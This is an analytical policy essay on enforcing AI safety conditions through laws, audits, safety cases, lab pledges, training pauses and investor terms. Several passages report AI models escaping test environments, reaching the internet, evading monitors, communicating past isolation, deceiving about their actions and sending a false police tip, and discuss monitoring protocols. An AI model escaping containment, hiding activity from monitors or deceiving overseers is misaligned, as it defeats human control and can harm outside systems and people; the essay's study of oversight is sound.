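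California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish frameworks. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, their frameworks must cover ten topics, including the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The frameworks must also describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

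But the developer chooses those thresholds, and it can change the framework later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore set a threshold so high that its models are unlikely ever to cross it, and still have a framework that covers every topic.

The Illinois law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. According to the technology distributor Carahsoft, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue, so *F* in the decision rule is very small.

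Before the Illinois bill became law, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Both states ask developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but this does not require them to have an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

A framework is still useful because employees can point to it when managers ignore it, and an auditor needs a written standard to audit against. But a provider that releases money when the framework is published has paid only for the developer's promise to follow it.

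### A safety case that a reviewer accepts

In a safety case, a developer makes a specific claim about safety and tries to justify it to someone who can say no. British regulators have long required safety cases from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An invented example for the protection of model weights might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A criminal gang could not steal the model's weights over the next year. |
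| Argument | A thief would have to copy the weights over the network, and staff would notice and stop the copying before it finished. |
| Evidence | The weights take up 2 terabytes. The servers that hold them can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, and staff check the logs every week. An outside team spent eight weeks trying to steal the weights and failed. |
| Doubt | The outside team never tried to bribe an employee, and the daily limit does not cover the backup servers. |

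At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy the weights, and staff would have checked the logs 28 times by then. The argument looks good for the main servers. But if the backup servers can send a gigabit per second, a thief could copy the weights from them in about four and a half hours. The weekly log check would come too late, so the reviewer should reject the case until the developer fixes the backup servers.

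Fixing faults like the one in the backups can make real compliance expensive, but a developer that wants only the approval can leave the backups out of the safety case. The document could still truthfully report the outside team's failure and the daily limit. To catch the omission, a reviewer would have to know the company's network well enough to ask about servers the document never mentions. Complying only on paper is therefore harder than it is with a framework, because the developer must answer questions about the document, but how much harder depends on the reviewer.

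Other industries have had safety cases that existed mainly on paper. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

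AI developers have less evidence to work with than aircraft engineers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even developers find many properties of their models hard to verify, because methods for understanding a model's inner workings are still inadequate. A safety case about how a model will behave therefore has to rely on imperfect evaluations, and OpenAI itself warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. This is harder still if the developer must make its case before a training run, as OpenAI has proposed, because the model doesn't exist yet and the evidence has to come from earlier ones.

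### An outside audit of practice

An auditor checks what a company does. It might compare access logs with the list of people allowed to see the weights, ask for the records of a safety test, or check whether computing time booked as safety research went to something else. Most of this evidence comes from records that the developer keeps, so a developer can comply on paper by having tidy records and well-prepared staff when the auditor comes, without following its own rules all year as honest compliance requires.

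Illinois is the first state to require such audits of frontier developers. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on site and restrict copying or note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, which include following the framework.

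Because the developer wrote that framework, a good audit result shows that the developer did roughly what it promised, whether or not the promise was adequate. This may encourage developers to promise less. A developer that commits to testing every model for three months risks a bad report if it stops after two, while one that commits to "appropriate testing" can hardly fail.

The public also sees only part of each audit report. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report that it redacts itself, with a description of why the redactions were needed. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. A cloud company that wanted to rely on these audits would need a contractual right to the full report.

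### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If the developer pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the developer happy. The Illinois General Assembly dealt with the most obvious form of this problem by barring either party from having a financial interest in the other and barring the developer from making the fee depend on the findings. But the developer still pays the auditor and chooses, every year, which auditor to use. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years. A harsh report would not affect this year's fee, but it would put $10 million of future income at risk. There are few frontier developers, so the auditor would struggle to replace the client.

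California has concentrated on who may be an auditor. AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, sets up a public register of auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, and nobody who held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months may work on the audit. The audit report must list anything the auditor could not examine.

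An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version lets them start negotiating for one as soon as the audit is over, so they may be lenient with a company they hope to join. Under the final law, reasonable payment for an audit also does not by itself compromise independence, and licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of the law's independence standards.

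AB 1405 does not require any developer to have an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes the register as preparation in case a later law does. California still had no such requirement in July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive reports that the governor signed SB 813 on the same day as AB 1405. SB 813 provides for outside organisations that assess AI systems, and the version before the committee would also have had a state commission write the safety standards. With standards written by someone else, a developer could not make its audit easier by promising less, which remains possible in Illinois.

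The same committee document describes a proposal by Anthropic that would let evaluators speak more freely. They would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review saying whether they disagreed with its main claims and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. Developers could stop them from revealing confidential information but generally not from publishing criticism. An evaluator with a public reputation to protect may be harder to influence, but a developer that still chose its evaluator could pick a lenient one.

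Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, they randomly selected some plants for a new system. These plants were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging an AI developer's safety work.

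A cloud company or investor could copy much of this without a new law. It could choose the auditor itself, pay the fee from the deal's funds, and pay for occasional repeat checks. The auditor would then depend less on the developer, but this would not help if the cloud company or investor also wanted the developer to pass.

### Easy to check, or close to safety

The following ranking is a judgment, with 1 as the best in each column.

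| Milestone | Ease of checking | Closeness to actual safety |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | 1 | 4 |
| Evaluation score | 2 | 3 |
| Outside audit of practice | 3 | 2 |
| Accepted safety case | 4 | 1 |

Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but its existence is very weak evidence of safety. A score measures something about the model, but it takes more work to check because the provider needs to know which version the developer tested and how many others it tried. An audit requires skilled people with access to the company, but it can show whether safeguards operate from day to day. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it is possible now or soon to verify whether developers follow safety-testing procedures, but does not say the same about a model's inner workings. A safety case is the hardest to check because it addresses what the provider actually wants to know, which is whether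 the system is safe enough.

The two orders are exact opposites, so a provider that picks the milestone it can check most easily gets the one that provides the least evidence about safety. The order of the middle two is debatable, because an audit against a vague framework may reveal less than a well-chosen evaluation. The safety case belongs in first place only if its reviewer has the skill and independence to reject it. Otherwise, it is little more informative than a published framework.

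## Laboratories' own promises and training pauses

When a company sets a safety condition for itself, the same managers write the milestone, judge whether the company has met it and decide whether to hold back the compute. If the condition becomes too expensive, they can change it instead of faking compliance or finding another supplier. Only the threat of consequences such as staff departures, a damaged reputation or a lost lawsuit discourages them from breaking it.

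### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the following four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because "to date" fixed it at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, however much it bought later. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold from late 2023 to the end of 2025, so a fifth of the late-2023 stock would have been only about 1.2% of the later total. The share would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

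The announcement also had no timetable. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, and that the team's compute had never come close to 20%. One source said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and the bulk in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have refused almost every request for three years without breaking its promise. A team member told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the 20%.

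By then OpenAI had disbanded the team. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Neither statement gave a figure for the compute the team had received. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic that August, and Lilian Weng, its safety lead, left in November.

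Nobody outside management could enforce the promise. It was a sentence in a blog post, no contract backed it, and no published accounts showed whether it was kept. The nonprofit board had legal authority over the company, but in November 2023 it had dismissed Altman, reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave, and lost most of its members. The team's leaders could complain or resign, and did both, but only after the compute had gone elsewhere.

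The press accounts rely on unnamed sources, several of whom may have been unhappy with OpenAI, and the team did publish research while it existed. Still, the promise was never fully a condition, because OpenAI's other research didn't have to stop or slow down if the safety team didn't get its share.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic would pause training or delay release if it could build more capable models faster than it could put the necessary safeguards in place. The policy set out those safeguards in AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which matched dangerous abilities with the protections they required. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that early policies from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also included conditions for halting development.

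Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic had to test for dangerous abilities each time the effective compute behind a model grew fourfold, and to leave a margin so that the tests gave warning before a model became dangerous. The second version, from October 2024, left the final decision on each model to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval. That version also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

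The clearest effect came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter third level of safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards included classifiers that screened conversations for weapons-related requests, and extra protection for the weights. Anthropic had prepared in advance, as the policy intended, publishing a prototype of the classifiers three months earlier and inviting the public to attack it.

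It is less clear whether Anthropic would have done this anyway. OpenAI added similar biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, but it was also following a gated policy, so its example doesn't show what a company without one would do. xAI, whose policy was still a draft, released Grok 4 the same month without a safety report. That is weak evidence that the written gates mattered, because xAI differed from the other two companies in many ways and may have had safeguards it didn't describe.

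Anthropic also loosened the milestone about a week before it had to meet it for the Opus 4 release. The revised policy no longer required the third level to stop theft by employees who already had access to systems that handled the weights. The change may have been sensible, since insiders are very hard to stop. But if a separate provider of compute or funding had set the milestone, the developer would have had to ask that provider for the change.

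Anthropic never announced a pause under the pledge, and in February 2026 it removed the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy. The new version substituted published safety roadmaps, regular risk reports, and a much narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. It added that evaluations often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements without government help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

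Chris Painter of METR told the same magazine that the change suggested safety methods were failing to keep up with capabilities. He also worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. Critics could add that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when pausing would have hurt the company, which is when such a promise matters most.

Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would not have made the world safer, but if so, the original pledge was never as strong as it looked. Under the decision rule, the pledge worked while the cost of real compliance (*c*) was the price of some classifiers and security engineering, but the company changed the condition once *c* might also include losing the race.

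### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small early example. Staff withdrew a model from internal use because it had failed in ways that existing evaluations did not cover, then restored limited access after adding new evaluations and monitoring.

The larger pauses followed two escapes. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Both pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, often while running code or using other tools.

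| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The July break-in, and signs that a new model had reached a critical level of hacking ability | A research model reached the internet |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models |
| Length | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | 11 days, until 1 October |
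| Required before restarting | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more evidence of aligned behaviour | No internet access, repairs to newly found flaws, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August pause while the largest runs stayed on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had also stopped research models from running code or using internet tools immediately after the July incident, then let workloads resume one by one as they met new controls. Safety research had priority in moving to the more secure systems.

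Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI had previously left some tool-using training and evaluation runs unmonitored, but it now required monitoring for all such runs if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier flagship. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This condition has a deadline and a consequence, but the staff who enforce it work for the company, which has an interest in continuing the run.

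OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute spent on running models) that it covered. If tool-using agents occupied 100,000 chips, for example, monitoring them would take about 20,000 more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI did not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so the extra cost was unwelcome. This 20% is separate from the 20% promised to the Superalignment team in 2023, and it amounts to less than 20% of OpenAI's total compute because it applies only to monitored inference. But it was easier to deliver, because a covered run could not go ahead without monitoring, whereas the Superalignment team had no runs it could block.

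OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. It had said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead, but neither of its posts gave a score or failure rate that would count as enough. Without such a threshold, an outsider could not have predicted the restart date or judged afterwards whether the restart was premature.

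Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the new model with the critical hacking ability, came out on 3 September. This was six days after the restart, but the release did not depend on the restarted run, which was for later versions of Astra. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The Next Web quoted Altman as expecting the pause to affect later models.

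OpenAI did publish encouraging results for Astra. In tests based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to get into forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Later in September OpenAI cancelled the release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was more deceptive about its own actions and more likely to exceed its authority than its predecessor. Good test results for one version are therefore a poor reason to release compute for the next.

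The security work was not sufficient either. OpenAI had announced in August that it was separating risky work from the internet so that no single breach would let a model out. It had judged its systems ready, but the research model reached the internet on about 20 September, some three weeks after the restart. The August requirements may still have been sincere, since even expensive, sincere work can miss a vulnerability.

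During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses and tightened its restrictions. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

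OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed, so other companies, customers and regulators could not read what it had fixed until the new training was well under way. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

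One of the September changes seems to have lasted. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published nearly seven weeks after the restart, OpenAI still said that frontier training should have no live internet access.

These pauses are hard to credit to any rule, because a company whose software has broken into other firms' computers has obvious reasons to stop and fix the problem, whatever its policies say. The incidents were in the news, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described growing scrutiny of all the frontier developers. OpenAI also faced legal pressure. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate framework to show how its practices met new requirements in California and the European Union. During the September pause, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails.

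The best evidence that a written threshold mattered comes from a narrower decision. When OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, it extended monitoring beyond training and evaluation to every use of the model with tools. The threshold led to burdensome safeguards for a model that had no part in the Hugging Face incident and had not yet caused one of its own. But OpenAI made that decision only weeks after the break-in had shown its managers what such a model could do, so the threshold may not have been enough by itself.

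The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is even weaker evidence. Altman described it as a normal business decision, made because the model would not have been good for users. If so, it is an example of the selection effect.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

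The guidelines call for evidence on the model's alignment and on how well the developer can contain and monitor it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set levels at which this would block a run. They should also store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models, inside or outside the company.

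The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run. All three work for the developer, and at least two are responsible for research the run would advance. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought the full list would be far better than existing practice but would not be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too. He also wanted developers to treat an attempted breach as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it.

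The guidelines ask for dissenting views before a run begins, but that works only if employees feel safe giving them. In early October OpenAI fired three researchers, who wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the same time. He argued, as quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that rules and new laws were not enough without a change of culture. Outsiders can't easily judge the dismissals, but an employee deciding whether to object to a large training run would surely notice them.

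By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, previously only an aspiration. It also said it now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved from internal use to release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is the most independent of these reviewers, but it is still part of OpenAI.

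No government has taken over the role. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offered to help developers work out good practice but said it was not seeking to mandate anything. OpenAI's proposals for international standards would not automatically create licences or require approval before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

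At the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested industry-wide capability limits. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each one. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

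### Anthropic slows down without a pledge

Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after giving up its promise to pause. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced on 30 November that pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, would start in January instead of November. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. More than 100 employees were moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

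The delay differs from OpenAI's pauses because no particular incident caused it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes Amodei as saying the purpose was to hold the company to a higher standard. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Under Gan's calibration for racing laboratories, a six-week delay against two equal rivals would cut a developer's chance of winning slightly, from 33% to about 31%.

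Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A share price can move for many reasons in a single day, but the rise might reassure managers who expected investors to punish a delay.

Publicity and politics may still have influenced the decision. Amodei announced the delay in an essay asking Congress for new rules. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the essay as "Part Two" of his September call for a slowdown. A company's call for a slowdown is more convincing if the company has already slowed down. Anthropic also did not say what progress would satisfy it, so nobody else can tell in January whether it has met its own milestone.

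One of Amodei's proposals would block developers from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. The proposal resembles the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, but as a law it would also apply to competitors. That difference is consistent with Anthropic's earlier explanation that it objected to pausing alone.

### Promises with no consequence attached

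Under other promises, no compute or money is withheld if a company falls short. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a zero does not prove that the weights were unprotected. A high score also does not prove that the commitments changed anything, because companies were already doing some of what they promised. MIT Technology Review looked at the first seven companies after a year and found better testing and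 watermarking, but no meaningful gain in transparency or accountability.

The White House Accord of September 2026, a 308-word document signed by Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, is less demanding. It says that developers should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* that it lacks the 2023 commitments' specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Without such guidelines, a researcher would struggle even to score compliance. When asked how the administration planned to monitor the companies, the White House did not answer directly.

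The government has other ways to pressure the signatories. The Federal Trade Commission announced an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies after the signing. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip to a police website, the White House said notification and remediation were "not optional". If the companies become more open in the coming months, the investigation may have contributed more than the accord.

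Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could reduce the biggest weakness of self-imposed conditions, which is that nobody outside the company can see whether it has met them. In October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing evaluators in. By the end of November METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

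METR's report on Anthropic and its pilot review with Redwood at OpenAI both made unflattering findings public, which is more than most voluntary promises have achieved. But the companies invited these evaluators and could presumably stop doing so, and Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that a company can pressure evaluators it hires. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". That would make evaluators harder to remove, but they would also need the power to delay a training run before a bad report could reduce a developer's compute.

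## Conditions set by investors and customers

A developer that breaks its own promise can decide the consequences itself, but an investor or customer can withhold money. Google and Microsoft each accepted a safety body as part of a deal with an AI laboratory, and neither body had much visible effect. OpenAI's investors and the US defence department pressed far harder for their conditions, but the investors wanted a new corporate structure and the department wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use AI.

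### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, its founders reportedly insisted that Google set up an ethics board. This reversed the usual roles, because the founders controlled the resource (their company) and the buyer had to meet the condition. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) puts the price at more than $500 million, while *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the magazine 1843, gives $600 million.

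The magazine also reported that a contract signed before the sale gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built, meaning a system that matches people at most kinds of thinking. That would be a great deal of power, but the board would gain it only if DeepMind built AGI. Neither company has published the contract.

The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies who sat on the ethics board, what it discussed and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said "We have convened our ethics board". Later accounts, including Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, describe a single meeting, which Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015. The Verge wrote in 2021 that the board's scope and membership had always been unclear.

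By then DeepMind's managers had spent years trying to get more independence from Google. Their ideas included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Singh, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. DeepMind was in a poor position to object because it had lost £477 million in 2019 and relied on Google to cover its losses.

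Google could meet the founders' condition by naming some people to a board. After the sale, the founders could withhold only their own work. They might have kept more influence by delaying part of the sale until the board had met several times and published its findings, although Google might then have rejected the deal. A secret board could have influenced decisions without outsiders knowing, but nobody has produced evidence that it did in more than ten years.

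### Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its main supplier of compute and a user of its models. The two companies later set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve powerful new models before either company released them.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine on users in India. It used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and the safety board had not approved the test. According to the Indian news site Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against it. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it.

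When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, Microsoft said it had looked again and found that some small tests had included results from an earlier version of the model. It also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed those tests beforehand. The Times reported this reversal in 2024, although Madhyamam places it after a New Yorker investigation that Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) dates to April 2026.

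Microsoft has admitted the bypass, so it is well established. The evidence for what Altman told OpenAI's directors is weaker, because some of it comes from people who tried to remove him. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations about the India test, according to Windows Central.

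If Toner's version is right, the safety board did not approve everything it received. But it had no way to punish Microsoft for going ahead without it, and no penalty is publicly known. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the episode was "kind of completely ignored". OpenAI could hardly retaliate by withholding its models from the company that supplied its chips and much of its money. Under the decision rule, even certain detection (*d* = 1) would not have deterred Microsoft, because the chance of a response (*w*) was close to zero.

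Microsoft also had a commercial reason to hurry, since it hoped an AI-powered Bing would win users from Google. In February 2023, Yusuf Mehdi, who ran its consumer marketing, defended public testing by saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

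### OpenAI's deadlines to restructure

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. At the time, a nonprofit controlled the company, and its for-profit arm capped investors' returns. According to press reports, the new investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company within two years.

The Japanese group SoftBank set a tighter deadline when it agreed in March 2025 to lead a round of up to $40 billion. If OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, the total would fall to $20 billion. The restructuring also needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both oversee charities and could have sued to stop it.

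| | 2024 investors | SoftBank | Attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they wanted | A conventional corporate structure | The same | Nonprofit control and safety oversight |
| Deadline | October 2026 | 31 December 2025 | Before the restructuring, with continuing duties |
| What OpenAI could lose | $6.6 billion | $20 billion | The restructuring itself |
| How to check | Read the company's legal filings | Read the company's legal filings | Read the new governing documents, then watch what the company does |

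OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion in December.

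The investors' conditions had almost every feature the decision rule favours. The sum was large, the date was fixed, and a company cannot fake a change of legal form that it must register with the state. But OpenAI also wanted the change, because its limits on investors' returns made it harder to raise the huge sums it needed. The deadline therefore probably affected when OpenAI restructured more than whether it did.

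The investors also accepted less than OpenAI had planned to give them. In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. SoftBank still paid in full. It needed to be able to own ordinary shares in the company, but it accepted that a nonprofit would choose the directors.

Both funding conditions concerned corporate form, and the reported terms required no safety measures. OpenAI accepted its safety obligations to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company but can observe its board meetings. On safety and security questions, the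 company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

The investors' deadline probably gave the attorneys general more leverage over OpenAI. A long court case could have cost OpenAI $20 billion of SoftBank's round even if it had eventually won, so accepting a few safety terms to avoid one was a small concession. A regulator that wants a safety condition may therefore do best to ask for it when a developer needs the regulator's sign-off by a certain date.

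That advantage mostly disappeared when the restructuring closed. The attorneys general can still sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments, but only if they learn of the breach. The committee's power to stop a release remains untested in public. The closest case so far is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Altman called a business decision.

### The Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions

In July 2025 the US defence department (now also called the Department of War) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses".

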